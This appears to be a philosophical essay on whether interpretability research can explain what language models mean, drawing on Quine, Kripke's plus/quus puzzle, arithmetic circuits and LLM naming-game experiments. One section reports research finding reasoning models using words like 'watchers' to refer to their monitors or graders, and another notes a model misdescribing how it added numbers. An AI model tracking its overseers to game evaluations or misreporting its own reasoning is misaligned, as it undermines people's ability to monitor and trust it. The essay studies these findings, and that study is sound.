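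A high score on any of these tests can mislead. If a test only requires animals to be closer to other animals than to furniture, two models can both pass it even if they place every animal differently relative to the others. Matching ten items is far easier than matching ten thousand. A high cosine similarity is weak evidence of a match if the vectors for unrelated texts all point in roughly the same direction, as they do in some models. So a claim that models converge needs a baseline, such as the score for mismatched texts or for an untrained network, and a statement of how detailed the match is.

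### The relabelling problem

Even a perfect match may not show what each point stands for. Suppose, for example, that the words "king", "queen", "woman" and "man" are placed at the corners of a square, in that order, and then erased. There are 24 ways to write them back, and eight of these keep every distance between words the same. These eight are the square's four rotations, including the original arrangement, and its four reflections.

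The word-vector equation king − man + woman = queen doesn't distinguish the original arrangement from the other seven, because it requires only that king and woman are at opposite corners, as are queen and man. One of those seven swaps every male word with its female counterpart.

Adding more words can remove this ambiguity. If "prince" is placed very close to "king", on the diagonal from "king" to "woman", only two of the 120 ways to assign the five words to the five points preserve all the distances. "Prince" has to stay next to "king", so both are fixed, and so is "woman" in the far corner. "Queen" and "man" can still change places because they are equally far from "prince". A sixth word off the diagonal, such as "beard" placed nearer to "man", rules out that swap. A real vocabulary has many thousands of words and probably very few symmetries, which may partly explain why Jha and colleagues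 could manage without pairs.

But a unique match still only connects one set of points with another. We know that a corner stands for kings because we labelled it "king", a word we already understand. Matching the unlabelled points of two models would be like lining up two dictionaries in scripts that nobody can read. The match would be real and might be useful, but we still wouldn't know what the words in either dictionary meant.

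Othello-GPT is a practical example. The rules and starting position of Othello look the same in four orientations of the board, so the pattern of legal moves alone doesn't determine which corner is A1. Nanda and colleagues knew which square each probe read because they had trained the probes on boards they labelled themselves. Their evidence that the network tracks a board is excellent, but only the notation that players use links the network's states to particular squares.

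### Quine's rabbit

The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine raised this difficulty about human language. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, retells Quine's story of a linguist who meets a speaker of an unknown language. The speaker points at a rabbit and says "gavagai", which could refer to the rabbit, its ears, its whiskers or the animal in that position. Quine called this the inscrutability of reference. Demichelis compares the linguist to an image classifier that learned to associate wolves with snow because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow.

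Quine's problem is harder than this comparison suggests. A photograph of a wolf on grass would expose the classifier's mistake, but tests of this kind cannot rule out some of Quine's alternatives. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also attached rabbit parts, so pointing cannot distinguish them. The linguist might ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but he would first have to translate "same", and with a strange enough translation of "same", the answers would still fit reading "gavagai" as rabbit parts.

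Suppose that "the Golden Gate Bridge" referred to the Eiffel Tower and "the Eiffel Tower" to the bridge, and that "is in San Francisco" were true of exactly those things whose swapped partner is in San Francisco. Then "the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco" would still be true. If we reinterpreted the rest of English to match, every sentence would keep its truth value and every good inference would remain good, even though many words would refer to different things. Adding more words wouldn't help, since we could reinterpret those too. This difficulty underlies the reinterpreted English of Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who reject the idea that relations between concepts could give a model's outputs meaning.

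One reply is that reference depends on causes. People say "the Golden Gate Bridge" because of dealings with the bridge, and the tower in Paris has little influence on their use of the phrase. Quine's defenders can answer that the word "cause" can be reinterpreted too, but this seems to miss the point, because the reply relies on the causal connection itself, whatever we call it. David Lewis proposed instead that when several candidates fit a word equally well, it refers to the more natural one, which favours rabbits over attached parts of rabbits. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on facts about the world outside the system of words to fix reference.

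Inferentialists can appeal to the moves into and out of language, from perception to speech and from speech to action. When someone looks at the Golden Gate Bridge and names it, their perception ties the name to the bridge rather than to the Eiffel Tower. A model that accepts photographs has a similar tie, since its bridge feature responds to pictures of the bridge. This rules out the tower, though not a duplicate bridge on Twin Earth, but it makes meaning depend on a relation to the photographed object as well as on relations between words.

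Quine answered that we can say what a word refers to only relative to some background language, and that in practice we take our own language at face value. If so, an interpretability researcher who labels a feature in English is taking English at face value, as every translator does with their own language.

A strict structuralist could also say that meaning does not include reference. Then the swap would not change meaning, and a complete map of a model's internal relations could be a complete account of what its words mean. But "the Golden Gate Bridge" would then mean the same thing for us as for people who used it to talk about a tower in Paris.

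## Correct and incorrect use: what would make a model mean "plus"

Knowing how a word relates to other words may not tell us which uses of it are mistakes. Answering 115 to "68 plus 57" is a mistake for someone who means addition by "plus", but may be correct for someone who means something else. So if a model means addition by "plus", some fact must make 125 correct and 115 an error. Researchers have traced how several networks add, so arithmetic is a good test of whether that fact could be inside a network.

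### Plus and quus

The problem comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57. (You have, of course, but there are always larger numbers that you haven't added.) Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant quus, a function with this definition:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57
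x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have done fits quus as well as it fits addition. If you meant quus, the answer to "68 plus 57" that agrees with your past meaning is 5. The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125, but asks what fact about you made "plus" your word for addition rather than quus. If you reply that you learned a general method, such as counting two heaps of marbles together, the sceptic can ask the same question about "count", because you have only ever counted finitely many heaps.

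The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that Kripke presented this argument as it struck him when he read Wittgenstein, without endorsing it. The main entry, *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, quotes Paul Boghossian's observation that the argument would apply to anything said to have content, mental or not. That includes the features of a neural network. A researcher who labels a feature "addition" has seen it respond to finitely many inputs, and those responses fit other labels too.

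The most popular answer is that what you mean depends on your dispositions. You mean addition by "plus" because you would give the sum if asked, even for numbers you have never added before. This answer suits networks well because a network's parameters determine its output probabilities for every prompt it can take.

Kripke had three objections to explaining meaning by dispositions. Dispositions are finite, since you would die before finishing a sum with enough digits, so they also fit a function that differs from addition only on sums too long for you to finish. They include errors, so a man who regularly forgets to carry would count as meaning some other function and always computing it correctly. And they determine only what you *will* say, whereas meaning addition by "plus" is supposed to determine what you *should* say.

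### A network with only 12,769 questions

The finiteness objection has little force against the small network that adds modulo 113. The version in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) accepts only the numbers from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The researchers trained it on 30% of these, about 3,830, and tested it on all the others.

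Kripke's sum is one of the 12,769. Modulo 113, 68 + 57 is 12, because 125 is 12 more than 113. Of the five speeds at which the network turns numbers into angles, the slowest is 14/113 of a circle for every 1 added. At that speed, the calculation is:

1. 68 becomes 68 × 14/113 of a turn, which is 48/113, or about 153°, after dropping the whole turns.
2. 57 becomes 7/113 of a turn in the same way, or about 22°.
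3. The network combines these into an angle of 55/113, or about 175°. It works with sines and cosines, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
4. It scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between this angle and the answer's own. The angle for 12 is also 55/113, so 12 scores 1. The angle for 5, the quus answer, is 70/113, so 5 scores about 0.67.

The other speeds are 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn. If all five counted equally, the answer 12 would get a total score of 5, and the answer 5 would get about −0.4. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. When they removed all the others instead, it did slightly better than before.

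The sceptic has little room to argue here. If a rival function gives a different answer from addition for some pair of numbers the network can take as input, anyone can run the network on that pair and see which answer it gives. If the rival differs only for numbers too large for the network to take as input, the difference doesn't matter.

But this doesn't settle whether the network is adding *numbers*. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that networks that learned to multiply modulo a prime do it by adding discrete logarithms. A number's discrete logarithm is the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number. For example, to multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, we can use base 3. Modulo 7, 3² is 2 and 3³ is 6, so the logarithms are 2 and 3, which add up to 5. The answer is then 3⁵, or 243, which is 5 modulo 7. Multiplying directly gives 12, which is also 5 modulo 7. This is a small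 case of the relabelling problem, because whether such a network adds or multiplies depends on which number each token stands for, and the researchers decided that when they wrote the training data.

### Sums without a largest case

Ordinary addition has no largest sum, but Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three language models on a finite set, all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, which they analysed most closely, got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

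They found that the models represent a number as a point on a kind of helix, which combines four circles with a straight line. On the circle with period 10, for example, numbers that are 10 apart share a position. To add two numbers, a model rotates one position by the other. For 68 + 57, this gives:

| Part of the helix | 68 | 57 | Combined | What the answer must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle with period 2 | 0 | 1/2 turn | 1/2 turn | Odd |
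| Circle with period 5 | 3/5 turn | 2/5 turn | 0 | A multiple of 5 |
| Circle with period 10 | 8/10 turn | 7/10 turn | 5/10 turn | A number ending in 5 |
| Circle with period 100 | 68/100 turn | 57/100 turn | 25/100 turn | A number ending in 25 |
| Line | 68 | 57 | About 125 | Near 125 |

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move both numbers to the last token, where multi-layer perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum. Later layers turn that helix into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this account by patching. Replacing the real activations with their fitted helix preserved most of the effect. They couldn't isolate how the model combines the two helices, but they suspect it uses the same identities as the small network.

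Kripke's 5 happens to be like 125 in being odd, a multiple of 5 and a number ending in 5, so the two numbers have the same position on three of the four circles.

Finding this circuit is better evidence than a list of correct answers. To compute quus, a network would need some part that detects when a number reaches the threshold and switches the answer to 5. If researchers look for such a part and find none, they have some reason to expect ordinary sums on inputs they haven't tried. But GPT-J may have its own threshold. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a sharp break at 100 in how it represents numbers, which suggests that it treats three-digit numbers differently. The circuit they traced for two-digit numbers is compatible with both general addition and a function that differs from addition on larger numbers. Tracing larger sums would help, but researchers can trace only finitely many.

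In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found some evidence that the way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds isn't specific to written sums. When the model adds 36 and 59, it gets the last digit from a feature that works like an entry in a memorised table, giving 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The same feature is active when the model predicts the publication year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, which is 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998, which suggests that it uses the feature to add here too.

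When researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They found no sign of this in the computation. So the rule the model states can't be what makes it mean addition, at least if the rule is supposed to guide its answers. A stated rule wouldn't have satisfied Kripke's sceptic anyway, since he could ask what the model means by "carry".

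### A Kripkean test for language models

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, use the sceptic's argument to criticise how researchers evaluate language models. They say these models implement the idea that meaning is use, because they learn what words contribute from the contexts in which the words occur. But a finite record of use doesn't determine a rule, and success on new examples only lengthens the record. They propose testing two capacities that they think people rely on to go beyond examples: abstraction, which replaces particular values with variables, and recursion, which applies a procedure repeatedly to its own output.

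The researchers first trained models on sums up to a certain length and then tested them on longer ones. Lucie-7B, trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, got 98.6% of sums within that range right, but only 13.6% with one or two more digits and 2.3% with three or four more. Giving Qwen3-0.6B a way to track which column each digit belonged to raised its accuracy on sums with three or four extra digits from 0% to 34.2%. In Llama-3.2-1B, a different kind of training made the last digit of the sum much easier to read from the activations, raising a probe's accuracy from 12.7% to 84.8%, but the model still failed on longer sums.

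The abstraction test used 214 pairs of word problems. In one, Janet has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to produce the formula (a − b − c)d, then use its own formula on a similar problem about ceramic blanks. When the models solved the second problem of each pair directly, Qwen3-32B got 91.6% right and Qwen3-8B got 90.2%. When they had to use their own formulas, they got 86.9% and 72.0%.

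The recursion test gave the model a rule for adding column by column and required it to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it followed the rule correctly in only 24 of those 90. It got 39% of 35-digit sums right.

These results support the claim that a correct answer doesn't show which procedure produced it. They are a weaker response to Kripke. A model that passed every test would still have a finite record, and the sceptic could ask what it means by the minus sign in its formula. Barman and colleagues dismiss earlier tests of particular rules as showing mastery of only another finite set of uses, but their own tests have the same limitation.

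Failing the tests doesn't show that a model means something other than addition either. A person who gets a 35-digit sum wrong still means addition by "plus". Barman and colleagues reply that a model that had learned the rule should get gradually worse, but the models they tested fail abruptly. This is a fair point, though they admit that their experiments don't fully separate trouble with the rule from trouble representing long numbers. The models also have at most 70 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems.

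### An answer that is ten too low

GPT-J gets 19.5% of its two-digit sums wrong, and more than half of its wrong answers are numbers. Of these, 45.7% are exactly ten too low and 27.9% are exactly ten too high. If what GPT-J means by "plus" is whatever function matches the answers it is disposed to give, none of these answers are errors, because it would mean a function that sometimes gives ten less or ten more than the sum.

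Kantamneni and Tegmark's analysis suggests that these errors arise when GPT-J's later layers turn the helix into an answer. The scores these layers give to possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so a number ten away from the sum also scores well. The scores are also slightly higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why answers are more often too low. The researchers also considered whether GPT-J was failing to carry, but answers that are ten too low would then be especially common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and they weren't.

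This looks like a reply to Kripke's second objection. If the network computes the right sum but reads it out incorrectly, we can distinguish its computation from its output. But the evidence is incomplete, because the patching experiments covered only sums that GPT-J got right. They don't directly show that it builds the right helix when it answers wrongly.

Leaving out the wrong answers was sensible, because the aim was to find out how the model adds. But the researchers had to rely on arithmetic, not the network, to tell which answers were wrong. If a company had trained a network to understate certain totals by ten and it had ended up with GPT-J's parameters, its activations would be the same, but 115 could be a correct answer to 68 + 57. The circuit explains why the model outputs 115 in either case, but it doesn't determine whether 115 is a mistake.

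The small network has the same problem. Testing all 12,769 pairs shows exactly which function it computes. But if its answer for one pair doesn't match addition, the full table still doesn't show whether it failed at addition or correctly computed a function that differs from addition only on that pair.

### What a model should say

Kripke's third objection is that dispositions can't explain the "should" in "you should say 125". Philosophers who think meaning is essentially normative disagree about where the norms come from. *The Normativity of Meaning and Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that meaning could be essentially normative whether or not convention is involved.

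The "should" may mean only that you should say 125 *if* you want to keep to what you meant. *The Argument from Normativity against Dispositional Analyses of Meaning* suggests a stronger requirement, that something can determine the correct use of a sentence only if it can motivate the speaker to use it that way. Being disposed to say 125 isn't a reason to say it, so dispositions would fail this test. A circuit would probably fail too, because it causes the model's answer without giving the model a reason for it.

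The stronger requirement, that someone be obliged or even motivated to give the correct answer, seems too demanding. A spy who deliberately reports a false total may be doing what she should, and the total is still wrong. But a theory of meaning has to at least separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and a description of what a network does can't separate them without some standard of correctness.

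### Where a standard could come from

One possible standard is the answer the network would give if its parts worked without noise. Linguists similarly distinguish competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, which also reflects slips and limits of memory. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) thinks it may be premature to use this distinction to dismiss language models as mere imitators of performance.

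The small network is easy to idealise because its algorithm always gives the right sum if it runs exactly, so any other answer is due to noise. For GPT-J, we have to decide what counts as noise. If we ignore the break at 100 and extend the helix forever, we get addition. If we treat the break as part of the design, we may get something more like quus. Kripke would object that we can't choose the first option just because it gives addition, since that assumes what we set out to explain.

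The ideal can't be one particular algorithm either. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports earlier work in which networks trained with different settings learned different circuits for the same task. Yet the right answer to 68 + 57 modulo 113 is presumably 12 for all of them. An internal explanation can describe the algorithm a network uses, but the researcher chooses the idealisation.

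Teleosemantics, a family of philosophical theories, bases the standard on history. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive. A heart that stops has failed at that function and hasn't acquired a new one. In these theories, an internal state similarly represents whatever selection gave it the function of representing, so it can fail at that function and misrepresent.

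Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. The problem is how a network's vectors could be about the world without people reading meaning into them. They argue that an internal state is about something if it has the right causal and informational relations to that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying this information. Training can provide such a history, so they think models can meet both conditions without a body or senses.

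This works fairly well for the small network, which was trained to produce correct sums modulo 113. The sceptic can object that training rewarded only 30% of the sums and that a quus-like function could agree with all of those, but it is still reasonable to say that training selected the network's general circuit for adding. Nanda and colleagues found that the network first memorised its examples, then built the general circuit, and finally lost the memorised part because training penalised large parameters. The general circuit survived because it gave the right answers with smaller parameters than memorising required. It gets those answers by adding angles, and it does the same on the other 70% of the sums.

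A language model's training provides a less clear standard. The first stage rewards predicting text, and people sometimes write wrong sums. If a model completes "2 + 2 =" with 5 in a passage about *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, it is doing what this training selected for. Later training, in which software checks the model's arithmetic, would select for correct sums instead. A model trained in both stages might have circuits with different functions, and finding out which stage shaped each one would take some work.

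An explanation limited to the network's internals can't include a history of selection. Suppose a random process happened to produce the same parameters as training. The two networks would have the same circuits and give the same answers, but on a teleosemantic theory only the trained one could make a mistake. A wide mechanism could include the training, and would then contain the standard of correctness as well as the circuit.

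In the solution he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke gives up looking for a fact about one person that makes "plus" mean addition. Instead, we say that someone means addition when their answers agree with ours. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains this with the word "green". *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies the idea to machines and argues that a machine can match the patterns of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does.

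Barman and colleagues think this solution suits people better than models. A speaker is answerable to a community that keeps correcting her, while a model's test answers are only compared with a fixed record of past judgements. This contrast is weaker for a chatbot whose users complain about its sums, particularly if developers train later versions on the complaints. Barman and colleagues also point out that a community's practice determines which answer is correct but doesn't explain what capacity produces it. A circuit explains how a model got 115 but doesn't establish that 115 is wrong.

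It is also unclear how well appealing to a community answers the sceptic. Its members have finite dispositions too, and nobody has added two numbers with a trillion trillion digits. They can also all make the same mistake. How groups establish standards is a question about convention.

A model may still contain something like its own standard of correctness. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that responds to errors in computer code, and another model might have one that responds to wrong sums. Researchers could then explain how the model detects its mistakes and perhaps why it corrects them. But such a feature could also respond to 125 as the sum of 68 and 57, even though that answer is correct.

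## Meaning produced by a community

Kripke's answer to the sceptic about "plus" relies on a community whose members mostly agree. Many critics of interpretability research go further and hold that communities produce all linguistic meaning, so researchers won't find meaning by studying one network. They may be thinking of a population's shared habits, of the work people do to understand one another in conversation, or of a culture's accumulated writing.

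### Habits, conversations and cultural technology

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of convention in 1969. British drivers keep left because other British drivers do, and they would keep right if the others did. Similarly, English speakers call a certain bird a "penguin" because other speakers do, though another sound would have worked as well. So the word's meaning in English is a fact about a population. A scan of one speaker's brain might show how she uses the word, but not that anyone else uses it the same way.

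People agree less about meaning than this suggests. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites research that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that the others meant the same thing. The paper compares a language to a codebook that a community maintains, in which each word is an index and each person privately supplies the content. If this is right, the convention for "penguin" roughly settles which birds the word applies to but leaves open much of what people understand by it.

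Other philosophers and linguists, many of them influenced by Wittgenstein, think meaning depends on interaction. When a listener says "Huh?" or "Which one?", the speaker tries again. The linguists Mark Dingemanse and Nick Enfield study this process, called repair. Pairs of people also create new expressions as they talk. In one experiment that Xie and Alanwar describe, a speaker first calls an abstract figure a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and after several rounds the pair just say "the ice skater". When people communicate by drawing, their pictures become arbitrary symbols only if they give each other feedback, and outsiders can't read those symbols.

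Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, argues that language models lack most of what makes exchanges between people meaningful. He distinguishes context, which includes the situation and the world people live in, from co-text, which is only the surrounding text. "This is a very insightful paper" can be praise or sarcasm depending on the context, but a model has only the co-text. Durt's main opponent, the computer scientist Christopher Manning, points out that someone who has never come across a shehnai learns part of the word's meaning when told that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. Manning concludes that models, too, learn meanings from connections between words. Durt replies that the listener learns something only because she already understands words such as "oboe".

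This is a good reply to Manning's example, but it leaves interpretability researchers plenty to study. Durt thinks models make up for missing context remarkably well, because the patterns in human writing are intertwined with the situations in which people make sense of it. A model's activations could therefore be good evidence about context. Chatbots also take part in something like repair. If a user asks about bats and gets an answer about baseball, she can reply that she meant the animal, and the model will usually switch to that meaning. Cowley, who thinks people add the meaning to a model's outputs, would presumably credit the user with all of the repair.

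A third version treats models as a way of reorganising what other people wrote. According to *Technohybridism*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued this in 2025, calling large models cultural and social technologies and comparing them to markets, bureaucracies and the printed word. A market price carries information from thousands of buyers and sellers, though none of them meant to send it, and it would be odd to ask what the market means by the price. Someone who thinks of models this way may find it just as odd to ask what a model means. But they have no reason to object to explanations based on circuits and features, which could show how the model reorganises its sources.

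### Naming games with groups of models

Researchers have also tested whether groups of models form conventions among themselves. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a naming game with three versions of Meta's Llama and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each trial, every player, or agent, was a copy of the same model. The game works like this:

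1. Software picks two agents at random from a group, usually of 24.
2. Each agent outputs a name from a list, usually ten letters of the alphabet in random order.
3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. The software adds the result to each agent's memory, a record in its prompt of its last five interactions.

The prompt describes a two-player game and asks which name Player 1 should pick. It doesn't mention a group, and the agents get no points for agreement across the group.

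The groups agreed anyway. At first most pairs failed to match and several letters were about equally common. Then one letter spread until every agent used it. With three of the four models this took no more than 15 rounds, where a round has as many pairings as the group has agents. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed, as did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet. (Those groups always ended up with "A", which individual agents overwhelmingly preferred from the start.)

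To separate the effect of the group from the preferences of its members, the researchers cut the list to two letters, Q and M. None of the four models had a statistically significant preference for either letter when its memory was empty, but the groups mostly settled on M. The researchers then tested how stable each convention was by adding committed agents, which always output the other letter.

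| Model | Runs that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 to how it responds to its memory. After one interaction, agents treated the two letters alike, keeping their letter if it had matched (99.4% of the time) and switching if it hadn't (97.3%). After two interactions, their responses favored M. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this make M slightly more common, so agents match on M more often and keep using it.

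The evidence of collective bias is weaker for Claude. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention also varied, from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. Experiments with people suggest that about 25% can be enough. Llama 3.1 groups that began with everyone using Q switched to M without any committed agents. The researchers ran each of these tests only ten times, or three times for Llama 3.

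### Whether the agreement is a convention

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise two objections. One is that the game's code cuts an agent's list of names down to the last one that matched, so the agent trivially keeps using that name. The other is that the models were probably trained on the research on such games and may be reproducing its findings. Barrie and Törnberg gave each of 14 models the rules ten times and asked whether the setup reminded them of anything. Most of the models identified a coordination game and answered that the best move after a success is to repeat it. The models did less well at predicting how the game would end.

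In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that the models took the game to have only two players. In a group, different pairs first agree on different letters, so if every agent stuck to its first successful letter, the group would never agree. A memorised ending also wouldn't explain how a few committed agents can overturn a convention. They say the rule about lists of names is a standard part of the game, and that it can't account for bias across a whole group because it acts on single agents.

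The reply is convincing about which letter wins, since no textbook on coordination games contains the result that M beats Q, but less so about the agents' strategy, because a model could easily have learned from its training text to repeat what worked. That possibility matters for using these games to simulate human society, but less for the dispute about meaning, because people also learn from others how to coordinate. Barrie and Törnberg themselves mention that economics students are more likely than other people to reach equilibrium in such games.

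A model may also be able to identify the game when asked without relying on that knowledge while playing. Claude's description of how it added two numbers, for example, didn't match its computation. Barrie and Törnberg list sparse autoencoders among the promising ways to detect this kind of leakage, so finding out whether a model relies on what it knows about the game may require examining the network's internals.

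Agents in the game use a letter because others use it, as the committed minorities show. But Lewis's definition also requires members of a population to expect one another to conform and to know that the others expect the same. When Flint Ashery and colleagues asked models whether they were playing against one player or a population, every answer was that there were two players. It is hard to see how agents that take the game to have two players could have the expectations about a population that Lewis requires.

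The letters also don't name anything, so agreeing on M is like agreeing to drive on the left. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to language with a referential game, in which players use an artificial language to communicate about particular things. Shared vocabularies emerged between people, between models, and between people and models.

Later research suggests that figures such as 2% and 67% are best read as facts about particular models, now fairly old, with particular prompts. In the version of the naming game in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), a model answers yes or no to a word that another agent proposes. Sometimes it rejects a word already on its list, or accepts a new word and discards its own list, neither of which can happen in the classic game. The wording of the question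 can also bias its answers. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls social simulations with language models "emerging but still unreliable" and cites findings that the agents behave inconsistently.

### Words that no community taught

Some models use words in ways that no community seems to have established. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that reasoning models used ordinary words oddly in their written reasoning, the text they produce before answering. The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview with Apollo's Bronson Schoen, lists "craft", "vantage", "illusions", "watchers", "gloom" and "marinade". These words became much more common as the models were trained to solve tasks, and their meanings shift with context without becoming fixed. According to *The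 unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, "marinade" and "illusions" also appear in published reasoning from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, perhaps because these models share a base model with OpenAI's o3.

A later OpenAI study, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), tracked several such words through part of o3's training. In five test scenarios, o3 rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" early on. Later it used them more often, and more often to refer to something outside the scenario, such as whoever might be monitoring or scoring the model. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot this. The model also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for various things connected with deception, evaluation or alignment.

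"Watchers" is a weak counterexample to the community view. An English speaker can easily see why a system that expects monitoring would produce that word, and people stretch words the same way when they make up slang. "Marinade" is harder to explain this way.

Several kinds of evidence could help to settle what a model means by such a word:

- *Use.* Researchers can classify what the word seems to refer to at each occurrence, as OpenAI did. This shows how a human reader interprets the word, and the reader may be wrong.
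- *Substitution.* They can replace "watchers" with "graders" in the written reasoning, let the model continue, and then try "birds" instead. If only "birds" changes what the model does, "watchers" probably works like "graders". If they can delete "marinade" without any effect, it may mean nothing at all.
- *Activations.* They can check whether a feature for monitoring is active at "watchers", and whether turning it down has the same effect as deleting the word.

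Substitution would have to be repeated many times. Schoen cites research showing that a sentence in written reasoning makes later actions more or less likely but doesn't determine them, so one altered continuation would prove little.

If all three kinds of evidence agreed, researchers would have good grounds for saying what "watchers" represents for the model. A defender of the community view could still call it a code rather than a word, because nobody could use it *incorrectly*. Wittgenstein argued similarly that someone who invents a sign for a private sensation can't tell using it correctly from only seeming to. The model's case is less private, because the reasoning is written down and the model processes each word again as it produces later ones. If a model wrote "watchers" for a monitor and then continued as if it had written about birds, that would look like a mistake by its own standard.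 But the shifting uses that Schoen describes suggest that some of these words have no stable standard.

### How models affect human usage

Models also influence people. *Technohybridism* collects estimates that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024 had been processed with a language model, and that by late that year writers had used one for roughly 14% of the text in United Nations press releases. Speech may be changing too. A preprint the paper cites found that words typical of language models had become more common in unscripted speech since the release of ChatGPT. It also reports that people adopted a chatbot's word choices after brief exposure to them, which is better evidence that models are causing the change than the trend alone.

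*Technohybridism* acknowledges that people can use a word more often without changing its meaning. Someone who starts saying "delve" more often may still use it in its usual sense. The paper proposes that meanings could also change, through a process it calls recursive semantic normalization. A model generates a wording, people select it, others take it up, and it persists in documents and habits. This can happen without anyone retraining a model on the results. To attribute a change to models, researchers would also have to show that it wouldn't have happened without them.

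Suppose a chatbot drafts letters for an insurance company and calls every complaint "resolved" once the company has answered it. Staff keep the wording because it is convenient, and it gets into the templates. At this stage the new use is what *Technohybridism* calls a semantic regularity, a recurrent pattern of use or interpretation. If clerks begin to correct customers who say that their complaint isn't resolved, the pattern has probably become a norm. The staff and the company made it one by taking up the wording, since the chatbot had no authority to do so.

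The paper is conceptual, and most of its evidence is about the first stages of the process. But if the process happens, it is awkward for critics who argue that mechanisms can't explain meaning because a community produces it. Something inside a network would be part of why "resolved" changed its meaning among the insurance staff, and researchers might even find the feature or the training examples responsible.

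### Explaining a group

Applied to communities, the critics' argument is that mechanistic explanations can't explain how words get their meanings, because communities produce those meanings and mechanistic explanations describe only single networks, none of which contains a community. The premise that they describe only single networks follows from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's model-level condition. But a group of interacting models is itself a wide mechanism. Its parts are the agents and their memories, which affect one another by exchanging names, and the pairing rule organises them. Adding committed agents is an intervention on this mechanism.

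Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, show how far such an explanation can go. They gave a model every memory an agent could have in a game with two words, and recorded the probability it gave each word. Each interaction has four possible outcomes, so for up to five interactions there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories. They could then use these probabilities to simulate groups of any size without running the model again, and the results closely matched games with the real model.

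For very large groups they replaced the simulation with an equation. If x_k is the fraction of agents whose memory is in state k, then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j)

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The first term covers agents leaving state k and the second covers agents entering it. The group can settle only where the two balance, and a small disturbance will push it away from some of these points but not from others. This explains why some large groups always end up with the same word, and why large groups of Llama agents sometimes never agree on "old" or "young".

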